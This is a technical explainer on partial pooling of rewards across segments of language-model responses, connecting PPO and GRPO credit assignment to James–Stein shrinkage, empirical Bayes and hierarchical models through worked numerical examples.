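# Partial pooling of reward across the segments of a response: when it reduces noise and when it hides errors

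## Rewards for whole responses, for tokens and for the spans between

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives scores for the results and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Developers of large language models use it after initial training on text to teach the models to follow instructions, reason through mathematics or carry out long tasks with software tools. The score, or reward, may come from a model trained on human preferences, another language model acting as a judge, or a mechanical check such as a unit test.

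A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the designers of its training must decide how much text each numerical reward covers. A sequence-level reward covers the whole response, and a token-level reward covers a single token. A reward can also cover a segment, which is a run of consecutive tokens such as a phrase, a sentence, a reasoning step or one turn of an agent. A single reward for the whole response mixes its good parts with its bad ones, but rewards for very small parts are hard to measure well. Statisticians face a similar problem when they estimate many related quantities from a little data on each. They often use partial pooling, which pulls each estimate some of the way toward a common value. Whether partial pooling also works for rewards depends on how training uses them.

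### From a reward to a change in the model

At each position the model gives a probability to every token it could write next, then draws one. A policy-gradient method (the "policy" is the model, seen as a rule for choosing tokens) samples a response and then adjusts the model's parameters so that each token in it becomes more or less probable in that context. On average the update is

∇J = E[ Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

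Here J is the expected reward, sₜ is the prompt plus everything written so far, aₜ is the token drawn at position t, and π is the probability the model gave it. Moving the parameters in the direction ∇ log π makes that token more probable. Aₜ multiplies this move, so a value of 2 moves the parameters twice as far as a value of 1, and a negative value moves them in the opposite direction.

That multiplier is the advantage, or how much better an action's expected outcome is than the average outcome from the same point. When only the finished response earns a reward, a token's advantage is the expected final reward after the token minus the expected final reward before it (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Segment Policy Optimization*). If a model halfway through a proof has a 60% chance of finishing correctly, and the next token lowers that to 45%, the token's advantage is −0.15. Similarly, a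 segment's advantage is the expected final reward at its end minus the expected final reward at its start.

Nobody can read these expectations off the model, so every algorithm has to estimate them. The simplest estimate is the reward minus a baseline, a number whose job is to make the updates less erratic. Suppose two responses to the same prompt earn 3 and 1. With no baseline the update pushes both of them up, the first harder than the second. Subtract their average of 2 and the first goes up while the second goes down. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains why this is legitimate: a baseline that does not depend on the token drawn leaves the expected update exactly as it was. (An average that includes the response's own reward breaks this condition, but the only effect is to rescale the update.)

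### PPO and GRPO

Two algorithms dominate current training pipelines, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026). The older, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), limits how far a single batch of data can move the policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) tested it on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. When PPO is used to train a language model, a second network, the critic, predicts at every token how well the response will eventually score. PPO compares those predictions with what follows to give each token its own advantage. In Lambert's example, the four tokens of one response get advantages of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5.

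The critic is the weak part. It is typically as large as the model in training, and it has little to learn from because each prompt is almost a separate environment, for which it may see only eight or so responses. Guo and colleagues argue that its predictions are often poor as a result, so the advantages are unreliable even though each token gets its own.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does not use a critic. The original version samples a group of responses to one prompt, scores each, and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers to a maths problem are right (reward 1) and six are wrong (reward 0), the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token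 in a response receives that response's advantage, so a correct line of algebra in a wrong answer gets the same −0.58 as the mistake that made the answer wrong.

*DeepSeekMath* also tested using a trained scorer to grade every reasoning step. Each token received the sum of the normalized grades from its own step onward. On a small model with 1.3 billion parameters, this did better than giving one number per response, which is early evidence that grading each step can help even when responses are short.

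### One harmful sentence in ten

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what to do after missing a dose of a blood thinner, and it answers in ten sentences. Nine are accurate and clear, but the seventh wrongly advises taking a double dose the next day.

Under a sequence-level reward, the scorer gives the whole answer a single score. If the nine good sentences outweigh the bad one and the answer scores higher than the rest of its group, the update makes every token more probable, including the advice to double the dose. If the harm outweighs everything else, the update makes the nine good sentences less probable along with the bad one. Training partly corrects this, but only over many samples. As long as the scorer detects the advice, answers that include it will score lower on average than answers that don't, which gradually makes the advice less probable.

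A token-level reward could in principle penalize only the offending words, but it is not obvious which ones they are. "Take" is harmless, and "two" might be the start of "two hours later". *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection, arguing that tokens are often fragments of words and that what a fragment contributes depends on the tokens after it. The usual reward model reads from left to right, so it has not yet seen those later tokens.

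With a segment-level reward for each sentence, the seventh sentence gets one low score that all its tokens share, and the other nine keep their own scores. The scorer can now judge a complete claim. Credit is still imprecise within the sentence, since "the" gets the same low score as "double", but this imprecision doesn't extend to other sentences.

### Responses have grown

Ten sentences are perhaps 250 tokens long. The main training run in *DeepSeekMath* capped responses at 1,024 tokens. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys credit assignment, which means working out how much each part of a response contributed to its outcome. It puts the typical response in early training on human feedback at about 500 tokens. Responses to hard competition mathematics problems now take 10,000 to 30,000 tokens or more. Agents, which alternate between writing and using tools over many turns,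 routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000.

Recent training set-ups support this. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) allows each rollout (one response or trajectory sampled during training) up to 60 turns and 65,536 tokens. *Doing More with Less Tokens* (2026) allows its coding agents 200 turns and a context of 131,072 tokens. These are limits, so the average run is presumably shorter. *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 to build software repositories with 700,000 tokens per rollout. That count probably includes context the model re-reads at each call, as the paper's figure of about a million tokens for such runs does. If so, the model wrote far fewer tokens than that.

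Standard GRPO assigns each of these rollouts a single reward, so a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse than in a single-turn task. That fits a simple model in which the turns contribute equally and independently, so each accounts for a hundredth of the variance in the outcome. Measured in standard deviations, though, the same model gives a factor of ten, so the estimate is best treated as showing the direction of the effect and its rough size.

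Coarse credit can still work at these lengths. Wang and colleagues gave every part of a run the same group-relative advantage, and their model's score on a repository-building benchmark rose from 52.5% to 58.5% in 48 training steps, though they also gave credit for partial progress when a run timed out. The main objection to using one number per response is that it is wasteful, and more so as responses get longer. *Doing More with Less Tokens* takes an intermediate approach, computing one advantage for each turn and applying it to all the tokens in that turn.

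### Two sources of noise

Finer rewards need finer measurements, and these go wrong for two separate reasons.

One is error in the scorer's judgement of a span. A second annotator, or a second run of the same judge model, may grade the seventh sentence differently. Yang and colleagues mention work that combines the votes of several reward models for this reason. Averaging repeated grades reduces the part of the error that varies between gradings, but not the part that all the gradings share. For example, a judge that lacks the knowledge that a double dose of blood thinner is dangerous will approve the sentence every time.

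The other source of noise is chance in what follows a span, which matters when only the final outcome earns a score. A proof may go wrong at the ninth step after a sound third step, or recover by luck after a bad one. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, explain in general terms that an action's effect is hard to separate from the effects of earlier and later actions, so the noise in the update grows as the task gets longer. This problem remains even with a perfect scorer. Sampling more continuations from the same point reduces the noise. If the true chance of success is 50%, one continuation returns either 0 or 1, with a standard error of 0.5. Averaging 25 continuations lowers the standard error to 0.1 but requires 25 times as much generation.

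The distinction between noise in the grading and luck in the response matters when setting the amount of pooling from measured noise. Running a unit test twice on the same finished program will usually give the same result, so the measured noise can be zero even if the program succeeded by luck. Many agent tasks have both grading noise and luck, for instance when a judge model grades a report that an agent wrote after a hundred turns.

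### Bias, variance and pooling

If we estimate the value of one sentence many times, the bias is the average estimate minus the true value. The variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their average. The mean squared error is the average squared distance of the estimates from the true value, and it equals the variance plus the square of the bias.

Suppose an ordinary good sentence has a true value of 3, in an answer whose sentences average 2. The scorer grades it either 2 or 4, with equal probability. For simplicity, assume the trainer knows the average exactly. No pooling gives the sentence its own grade as the reward. Complete pooling ignores that grade and gives the sentence the average. Partial pooling gives it the average plus a fraction w of the difference between its grade and the average, where w is called the shrinkage weight.

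| Method | Possible estimates | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling (w = 1) | 2 or 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Partial pooling (w = 0.5) | 2 or 3 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Complete pooling (w = 0) | always 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The compromise has half the error of either extreme. A weight of one half is best here only because the sentence's distance from the average equals the typical scatter of the grades around the truth. In general, the right weight depends on how large the noise is compared with the real differences between sentences. The same weight produces a much larger error for a sentence very far from the average, such as the advice to double the dose.

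A sequence-level reward is complete pooling across the response. Grading each sentence of a ten-sentence response separately involves no pooling between sentences, although each grade completely pools the tokens in its sentence. Partial pooling would keep the ten grades and move each of them toward the average for the response.

Whether the score of the whole answer is biased depends on what it is used to estimate. It is a badly biased estimate of the seventh sentence's value, but using it does not bias the average policy-gradient update. Over many samples, the other sentences' contributions to the seventh sentence's update cancel out, except for any effect the seventh had on what came after it, which should be credited to it anyway. The other sentences still add variance to the update.

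Mean squared error also weights variance and squared bias equally, but they are not equally harmful in training. Noise tends to average out over thousands of updates, whereas a bias that always points the same way accumulates. Schulman and colleagues, in the 2015 paper, consider bias the more harmful of the two because it can leave an algorithm at a poor solution even with unlimited data. They still accept some bias to reduce noise. Their estimator, which is standard in PPO, has a setting λ between 0 and 1. At 1, it relies on the rewards that actually followed, which is noisy but right on average. At 0, it relies on the critic's very next prediction, which is steadier but biased wherever the critic is wrong. Intermediate values worked best in their robot experiments.

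## How shrinkage estimators work

The best weight w for a single segment depends on how far its true value lies from the average, which a trainer can't see. Shrinkage estimators instead set w using the typical distance across many segments, which they estimate from how widely the scores spread.

### The two-level normal model

Suppose a response has N segments. Segment i has a true value θᵢ, and the scorer gives it a measured score yᵢ. The standard model uses a normal distribution (the bell curve) twice:

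θᵢ ~ N(μ, τ²)

yᵢ ~ N(θᵢ, σ²)

The segments' true values vary around a common mean μ with variance τ², the between-segment variance. Each score varies around its segment's true value with variance σ², the noise variance. We assume for now that σ² is the same for every segment and that the errors are independent.

We observe the scores but not the true values. Two segments may score differently because one is better or because the scorer made an error, and we can't tell which from those two scores alone. But the variance of the scores around μ is τ² + σ², so on average the scores spread more widely than the true values do. If we know σ², we can subtract it from the variance of the scores to estimate how much the true values vary.

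### Deriving the weight

In this notation, the partially pooled estimate is μ + w(yᵢ − μ). Write the score as yᵢ = θᵢ + eᵢ, where eᵢ is the scorer's error. The estimate then misses the truth by weᵢ − (1 − w)(θᵢ − μ). Since the scorer's error is independent of the true value, the expected squared miss is

w²σ² + (1 − w)²τ²

The w²σ² part is noise that stays in the estimate, and the other part is real difference that pooling removes. Raising w increases one and reduces the other. Setting the derivative to zero gives wσ² = (1 − w)τ², so the best weight is

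w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If the segments are all equally good, τ² and w are both 0, which is complete pooling. If the scorer makes no errors, σ² is 0 and w is 1, which is no pooling. When the two variances are equal, w is one half. At the best weight, the expected squared error is wσ², compared with σ² for the raw score.

This derivation uses only the variances, so it would also work for distributions that aren't normal. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) uses Bayes' rule to update a normal prior for the true value with normally distributed measurements. The mean of the updated distribution is an average of the prior mean and the data, each weighted by its precision (one divided by its variance). This is the same formula as above, and under the normal model no other estimate based on the scores has a lower expected squared error.

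Averaging n independent scores of a segment cuts the noise variance to σ²/n, which raises w. *Multilevel linear models* (Gelman and Hill, 2007) illustrates this with radon levels in 919 homes across 85 Minnesota counties. After adjusting for the floor where each measurement was taken, it estimates that log radon has a standard deviation of 0.76 within counties and 0.33 between them. With these figures, a county needs about five measured homes for its own average to get as much weight as the state-wide average. Lac Qui Parle County had the highest average, but only two homes were measured there, so its average gets a weight of about 0.27. A county with no measurements gets the state-wide average as its estimate.

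Almost complete pooling is sometimes appropriate. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2008), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, reanalysed experiments on how electromagnetic fields at 38 frequencies affect chick brains. Some frequencies had appeared to have a strong effect and others none, but the standard errors were large, and partial pooling moved nearly all the estimates close to a common value of about 0.1.

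### The James–Stein theorem

So far we have assumed that the true values come from a common distribution with a known mean and variance. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, proved a result without these assumptions. In his setting, the true values can be any fixed numbers. The scores are independent and normally distributed around them with a known variance, and the loss is the total squared error over all the units.

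Statisticians call an estimator inadmissible if some other estimator never has a higher expected loss and sometimes has a lower one. Stein proved that using the raw scores is admissible for one or two units but inadmissible for three or more. This was surprising because it holds even when the units are unrelated.

Stein's proof showed that a better estimator exists, without offering one ready for practical use. James and Stein (1961), in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, supplied an explicit formula. With noise variance 1, and S standing for the sum of the squared scores, the estimate is

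(1 − (N − 2)/S) yᵢ

For N ≥ 3, the James–Stein estimator has a lower expected total squared error than the raw scores, whatever the true values are. The expected total for the raw scores is N. For James–Stein, it is 2 when all the true values are zero and rises toward N as they move away from zero.

Zero is an arbitrary target. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, shrink toward the average of the scores instead, an idea they credit to the statistician Dennis Lindley. Writing ȳ for that average, the estimate becomes

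ȳ + (1 − (N − 3)σ²/S)(yᵢ − ȳ), where S = Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Because the target now comes from the data, N − 3 replaces N − 2. The guarantee then requires at least four units, according to Efron's textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*.

Stein gave a rough argument for why this works. With noise variance 1, the sum of the squared scores exceeds the sum of the squared true values by about N. When N is large, this excess is nearly certain, so we can be confident that the scores as a group lie too far from the target, even though we can't tell which ones do. Shrinking them all toward the target by the same factor corrects for this. With only one or two units, the sum of squares varies too much for the correction to reduce error reliably.

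The guaranteed gain can be very small. For ten units with noise variance 1, the raw scores have an expected total squared error of 10. Under Efron and Morris's formula, the expected total after shrinkage is at most 10 − 49/(7 + D), where D is the sum of the squared distances of the true values from their own mean. If all ten true values are equal, D is 0 and the limit is 3. The limit rises to 6.9 when D is 9 and to 9.5 when D is 90. When the true values are far apart, S is large, the factor is close to 1, and the estimator does almost no pooling.

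### Empirical Bayes

The factor in the James–Stein formula is an estimate of w. Under the two-level model, (N − 3)/S equals 1/(τ² + σ²) on average, so 1 − (N − 3)σ²/S equals τ²/(τ² + σ²) on average. Efron and Morris therefore interpret the estimator as the Bayes formula with the unknown mean and variance estimated from the same scores it shrinks. This is called empirical Bayes, whereas a strict Bayesian would have to specify μ and τ² before seeing the data.

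Estimating μ and τ² from the data reduces accuracy, more so when there are fewer units. Averaged over the two-level model, the formula with an estimated mean achieves a fraction (N − 3)/N of the error reduction possible if μ and τ² were known exactly, where N is the number of units. That fraction is 25% with four segments, 70% with ten, and 97% with a hundred.

The formula as written can also give a negative factor. This happens when the scores lie so close together that S falls below (N − 3)σ², and the best-scoring segment then gets the lowest estimate. Efron and Morris replace a negative factor with zero, which lowers the expected error further. The correction matters in practice because the factor is negative 36% of the time when ten segments have equal true values.

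Their best-known test used the batting averages of 18 major league baseball players over their first 45 attempts in the 1970 season to predict each player's average for the rest of the season. The estimated weight was only 0.21, meaning that most of the early differences between players were luck. After a transformation that gave the scores roughly equal noise, the total squared prediction error was 17.56 for the raw averages and 5.01 for the shrunk ones. Shrinkage gave the better prediction for 15 of the 18 players.

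### Ten segment scores

Suppose a scorer gives the ten segments of a response the scores in the top row below, each with a noise variance of 1. Their mean is 0.1, and their squared deviations from it sum to 14.92, so the shrinkage factor is 1 − 7/14.92 = 0.53. The highest score is 2.0 above the mean, so it shrinks to 0.1 + 0.53 × 2.0 = 1.16.

| Raw score | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −1.3 | −2.3 |
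|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunk estimate | 1.16 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.10 | −0.06 | −0.27 | −0.64 | −1.17 |

The gap between the best and worst scores falls from 4.4 to about 2.3. The average stays the same, and the ranking does too because every segment has the same noise variance. Scores near the mean barely move, while the worst score moves by more than one standard deviation of the noise.

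Estimating τ² by subtracting the noise variance from the sample variance shrinks the scores too much on average, because dividing by a noisy estimate of the total variance exaggerates the share due to noise. Here the sample variance is 14.92/9 = 1.66, so subtracting the noise variance of 1 leaves 0.66 for τ², which gives a weight of 0.40. Dividing 14.92 by 7 instead of 9 corrects for the excess shrinkage.

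Both figures are very imprecise. A standard 95% interval for the total variance τ² + σ² runs from 0.78 to 5.5, so the weight could be anywhere between 0 and 0.82. If all ten segments had the same true value, noise alone would produce a spread this large about 9% of the time. Ten scores from one response are therefore too few to decide with any confidence whether to pool heavily or lightly.

### Hierarchical Bayes when units are few

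Empirical Bayes picks one value of τ² and treats it as correct. Full hierarchical Bayes instead gives τ a prior distribution. It computes the weight and shrunk estimates for each possible τ, then averages the estimates, giving more influence to values of τ that fit the scores well and are more probable under the prior. For the ten scores above, this means averaging over a wide range of weights instead of using only 0.53.

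The averaging also gives more realistic error bars. A wrong weight causes the largest errors for the units farthest from the target, and Efron's chapter gives an approximate correction for this. For a unit three noise standard deviations from the target, with 17 other units to learn from and an estimated weight of 0.21, the interval should be about twice as long as one that treats the weight as known.

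*Estimation in Parallel Randomized Experiments* (Rubin, 1981) provides the classic small example. It analysed experiments in eight schools on coaching for the SAT, a US college entrance test, to improve the estimates of the coaching effect in every school, including the one with the largest observed effect. *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) used the same data to examine how much the prior for τ matters. With a flat prior on τ, the plausible values ran from zero to about 20 points, with a thin tail above that. An inverse-gamma prior, which many analysts had used as a neutral default, pushed τ toward zero and so shrank the schools' estimated effects much more. The data did not justify this extra shrinkage, since they fitted a wide range of τ values about equally well.

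Gelman then kept only three of the schools. With so few, the flat prior allowed implausibly large values of τ, which would lead to too little pooling. A prior that gently downweighted values far above 25 points gave more sensible results. He recommends the flat prior in general, but a more informative one when there are fewer than about five groups. With one or two groups, the flat prior leads to no shrinkage, which agrees with Stein's finding that raw scores are admissible there. He points out that the data can never rule out a between-group variance of zero.

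Hierarchical Bayes lets the analyst add outside knowledge about τ openly through a prior, for example from earlier responses, and it carries the remaining uncertainty about τ through to the estimates. The method itself adds no information about τ beyond what the scores and the prior contain. With hundreds of units, the prior hardly matters, and empirical Bayes gives nearly the same answer with less computation.

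### Lower total error, not lower error for each unit

The James–Stein theorem is about the total expected squared error across all units. Stein pointed out that if we care about only one of the true values, having other unknown values to estimate doesn't make that one easier to estimate. An estimator that lowers the total must therefore have a higher expected error for some units in some circumstances.

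Stein worked out roughly how large one unit's error can get when every other unit's true value is at the target. As that unit's true value moves away from the target, its expected squared error grows to about N/4 times the noise variance before the estimator reduces its pooling enough to bring the error down. At the worst point, this unit has as much error as all the others combined. He remarked that such a concentration of error may be intolerable for some purposes.

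A simulation in Efron's chapter shows that shrinkage can reduce total error while making the estimate of an outlier worse. Nine of the ten true values lay between −0.81 and 1.89, and the tenth was 4. Over 1,000 repetitions with noise variance 1, the James–Stein estimator that shrinks toward zero reduced the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13. It improved the estimates of all nine ordinary values, but the outlier's average squared error rose from 1.08 to 2.04.

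In the ten-score example, shrinkage moves the lowest score from −2.3 to −1.17. This reduces the error from 1.3 to 0.17 if the segment's true value is −1, but introduces an error of 1.13 if the true value is −2.3. Shrinkage helps whenever the true value is above −1.74, which has a probability of about 78% under the two-level model with a weight of 0.53. Pooling is therefore the better choice for this segment if the model is right, but it increases the error when the segment is as bad as its score suggests. Some estimators reduce this risk by limiting how far any one unit's estimate can move from its raw score, which gives up part of the overall reduction in error.

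The baseball player Roberto Clemente hit .400 in his first 45 attempts of a season, and shrinkage lowered his predicted average to .290. He hit .346 over the rest of the season, so the shrunk prediction was slightly worse than the raw one. His earlier seasons had already shown that he was an exceptional hitter, but the formula used only the 45 attempts.

### What the method assumes

Exchangeability fails in Clemente's case. Units are exchangeable if nothing known in advance distinguishes them, so that one common prior suits them all. The James–Stein guarantee on total error doesn't require this condition, because it holds for any fixed set of true values. But without exchangeability the gain may be tiny, and most of the added error will fall on the units known to be different.

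Shrinking toward a better target often restores the gain. Efron's chapter uses kidney function scores from 157 volunteers, which decline with age. The only 55-year-old scored −0.01, while a straight line fitted to all the volunteers gives −1.46 at that age. Shrinking toward the line instead of the overall average treats volunteers as exchangeable only after allowing for age. With noise variance 1, this volunteer's own score gets a weight of 0.70, and the estimate is −0.45. If the units fall into natural groups, we can also shrink each group separately. Stein recommended dividing very large collections this way, partly to limit the damage to outliers.

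Knowing the noise variance matters more. With one score per segment, we can estimate only the sum τ² + σ², so the same ten scores could come from a precise scorer grading very different segments or a noisy scorer grading similar ones. In the example, the weight would be 0.77 if the noise variance were 0.5 instead of 1, and 0.06 if it were 2. Stein showed that when the noise variance is unknown and the data contain no separate information about it, the raw scores are admissible again, so no estimator can guarantee an improvement.

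A separate estimate of the noise, for example from repeated measurements, restores the guarantee. James and Stein proved that an independent estimate with n degrees of freedom (roughly, n spare measurements) keeps a fraction n/(n + 2) of the improvement, or 83% for n = 10. Their formula for the expected loss also implies that shrinkage with a fixed but wrong noise variance still gives less total error than the raw scores on average, as long as the assumed variance is less than twice the true one. Assuming too low a variance only reduces the gain.

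When noise differs from unit to unit, each unit needs its own weight, τ²/(τ² + σᵢ²). Efron and Morris used such weights to estimate rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest raw rate was 29% above expectation, with a standard error of 30 percentage points. Shrinkage cut its estimate to 3.5% and moved it from first place to twelfth. The second-ranked city, at 21%, had a standard error of only 4 points, and its estimate fell only to 19%. Noisy measurements are more likely to produce extreme values, as Gelman and colleagues emphasize, so ranking by raw scores tends to put the least reliable units at the top and bottom.

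Shrinkage toward the mean does not remove an error that all the units share. If a judge model rates every sentence of a response one point too high, the mean rises by one point and the deviations from it stay the same. The shrunken scores are still one point too high, and the spread of the scores does not reveal the error.

The guarantee depends less on the scores being normally distributed. James and Stein stated a version for uncorrelated scores with any distribution whose tails aren't too heavy, although it covers only a small amount of shrinkage. The two-level model depends more on the shape of the distribution of true values. If nine segments are nearly identical and one is far worse, a single variance doesn't describe them well, and a common weight will pool the nine too little and the bad one too much.

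The remaining assumption is that the loss is total squared error, which counts one error of 2 the same as four errors of 1, and an error on a harmful sentence the same as an equal error on a dull one. James and Stein showed that a similar result holds for some losses that level off as the total squared error grows. The result is much less secure if one unit matters far more than the rest, because Stein expected an improvement only when at least three units carry comparable weight. He warned that shrinkage may improve little or not at all on the raw scores if the loss is the largest single error.

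## Whether a segment-level reward is a shrinkage estimator

A segment-level reward is an extreme case of shrinkage. It pools completely within each segment, where all the tokens share one number, and not at all across segments. The shrinkage weight w is 0 within segments and 1 across them. A hierarchical model would arrive at these weights only if the tokens in a segment all had the same true value and the segments had nothing in common. Real text is rarely like that, so hard borders are usually somewhat less accurate than partial pooling. Even when pooling makes the reward estimates more accurate, the training update doesn't always benefit.

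### Three ways to score one segment

In a segment of m tokens, each token has a true value, and the scorer gives it a score equal to that value plus an error with variance s². We assume for now that the errors are independent. The variance of the true values inside the segment, calculated with divisor m − 1, is t². Here s² and t² are the token-level counterparts of σ² and τ², which we used for segments within a response.

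With no pooling, each token keeps its own score, and the expected squared error per token is s².

A hard segment gives every token the average score. Averaging m independent errors leaves a noise variance of s²/m. But the tokens' true values also differ from the segment's true average, by (1 − 1/m)t² in mean square. The expected squared error per token is

s²/m + (1 − 1/m)t²

Partial pooling keeps a share w of each token's deviation from the segment average. The average still has an error of s²/m, and the deviations follow the usual arithmetic, with the best weight at w = t²/(t² + s²). The error becomes

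s²/m + (1 − 1/m) · t²s²/(t² + s²)

For ten tokens with s² = 1, the three formulas give these errors:

| Method | t² = 0.2 | t² = 1 | t² = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Segment average | 0.28 | 1 | 3.7 |
| Partial pooling | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Best weight w | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The segment average has lower total error than separate scores exactly when t² is below s². The segment length m affects the size of the difference but not which method is better, because m cancels when we set the two errors equal. If nine tokens have the same true value and the tenth differs from them by c, then t² is c²/10. The segment average therefore has lower total error unless the tenth token differs from the others by more than 3.2 noise standard deviations, though nearly all of the remaining error falls on that token.

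When the variances are known, partial pooling is never worse than either alternative, since w = 0 gives the segment average and w = 1 gives the separate scores. Compared with partial pooling, using the segment average for every token adds only 0.03 to the error when the tokens are alike (t² = 0.2), but 2.88 when they differ a lot (t² = 4).

The weight can be approximate. Partial pooling beats the hard segment at any weight above zero and below twice the best one, and it beats separate scores when 1 − w is above zero and less than twice its best value. With t² = 0.2, any weight between 0 and 0.33 improves on the hard segment. With t² = 4, any weight between 0.6 and 1 improves on separate scores. A weight estimated from ten noisy scores can easily fall outside these ranges, so a trainer would need to estimate the variances from many segments.

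*FORKGRPO* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for the case where every segment of a response shares one number. The method estimates the expected final reward at several points in a response by sampling M continuations from each, and takes the change from one point to the next as the value of the segment between them. However many whole responses the trainer samples, a single shared number has a mean squared error at least as large as the variance of the true segment values. Separate estimates have a mean squared error of at most 2ν²/M, where ν² is the largest variance the reward could have (0.25 if the reward is 0 or 1).

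If the true segment values have a standard deviation of 0.1, the shared number's mean squared error is at least 0.01, and separate estimates are guaranteed to have a lower error only with more than 50 continuations per point. With a standard deviation of 0.3, six are enough. These are worst-case figures, and fewer suffice when the chance of success is far from 50%. Jia and colleagues caution that lower estimation error does not guarantee better training.

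### Correlated errors within a segment

Averaging reduces noise less when the errors are positively correlated. If every pair of errors in a segment of m tokens has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is 1/m + (1 − 1/m)ρ times the noise variance of a single token. For ten tokens, that factor is 0.1 when the errors are independent and 0.55 when ρ = 0.5. Lengthening the segment to a hundred tokens with ρ = 0.5 only lowers it to 0.505.

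Scores of neighbouring tokens probably share errors. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) describes how a process reward model, which grades the steps of a solution, computes each score from the problem and everything written up to that point. Two neighbouring scores therefore depend on almost the same text, and an error in how the model interprets an early line can affect both.

When token errors are correlated, the hard segment has a lower error than separate scores only if t² is below (1 − ρ)s², because averaging removes only the part of the error that the tokens don't share. Suppose t² = 0.7 and s² = 1, so separate scores have an error of 1. A ten-token segment average has an error of 0.73 if the token errors are independent, but 1.18 if ρ = 0.5. Correlation also raises the best weight for partial pooling to t²/(t² + (1 − ρ)s²). With this weight and ρ = 0.5, partial pooling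 has an error of 0.68 when t² = 0.2 and 0.95 when t² = 4, compared with 0.73 and 4.15 for the hard segment.

Pooling across segments also helps more when the segment averages are noisier. Suppose the true segment averages have a variance of 0.5. If a segment's measured average has a noise variance of 0.1, the best estimate puts a weight of 0.83 on that average and the rest on the response mean, so not pooling adds little error. If the noise variance is 0.55, the best weight is 0.48, and shrinking toward a known mean would cut the mean squared error from 0.55 to 0.26. This assumes that errors are independent across segments.

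Errors can also be negatively correlated, which makes pooling work better. If a critic's prediction between two tokens is too high, the token before it gets too large an advantage and the token after it gets too small a one. Adding up the differences between successive predictions across a segment cancels every prediction except the first and last. If the critic's errors are independent and each difference has noise variance 1, the average over ten tokens has noise variance 0.01, compared with 0.1 if the noise in the differences were independent.

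Gong, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Segmental Advantage Estimation*, modify PPO along these lines. Standard PPO blends in the critic's prediction at every token, to an extent set by λ. Their version uses λ only at segment borders, which it places at tokens the model considered improbable. To analyse it, they assume segments of equal length M and a critic whose possible error grows exponentially with distance from the end of the response. The bias at the first token is then at most a constant times

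1 + (1 − λ)/(exp(M/β) − λ)

where β is the number of tokens over which the critic's possible error grows by a factor of about 2.7. With λ = 0.95 and β = 100, this expression is 1.83 for single tokens and 1.18 for segments of 20. It never falls below 1, because the critic's error at the starting point remains.

In their experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 40.98% on four sets of competition mathematics problems, against 38.89% for the better of two token-level versions of PPO. This argument for segments differs from shrinkage, which accepts bias to reduce noise. Gong and colleagues instead reduce bias by relying on a faulty critic less often. The bound also leaves out a drawback of long segments. With fewer predictions to use, each advantage depends more on chance in the rest of the response.

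### One outcome shared by every segment

When only the final answer earns a reward, the errors are correlated across segments too. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) explain this in *OPPO* for tasks with a right or wrong answer. Let V₀ be the model's chance of success at the start and R the outcome, 1 or 0. Each token's true advantage is the change it makes in the chance of success, which starts at V₀ and ends at R, so the advantages add up to exactly R − V₀. GRPO has no way to divide this total among the tokens, so it gives every token the same number.

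Suppose the model has a 60% chance of solving a problem. Before GRPO's rescaling, every segment gets about +0.4 if the answer is right and −0.6 if it is wrong. A sound first segment can therefore get either value because of chance in the tenth segment. This chance variation is the same in every segment's value, so averaging the values across segments removes none of it.

GRPO gives each token the whole of R − V₀. As with any sequence-level reward, a decisive token's expected update is therefore still correct, but every token's update is noisier. Li and colleagues describe the signal at the few decisive tokens as diluted in proportion to how few they are, which would be true if GRPO split R − V₀ among the tokens.

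Often only part of the error is shared. A judge that scores one response too high overall raises the mean of its segment scores but not their deviations from that mean, so the only noise that should affect the weight on those deviations is the unshared part, (1 − ρ)σ². With τ² = σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the best weight is 0.67. A trainer who used the total noise, σ², instead would get 0.5 and pool too much.

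*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a general formula for mixing a coarse and a fine estimate whose errors overlap. Let C and F be their mean squared errors and X the average product of their errors. The best weight on the fine estimate is

(C − X)/(C + F − 2X)

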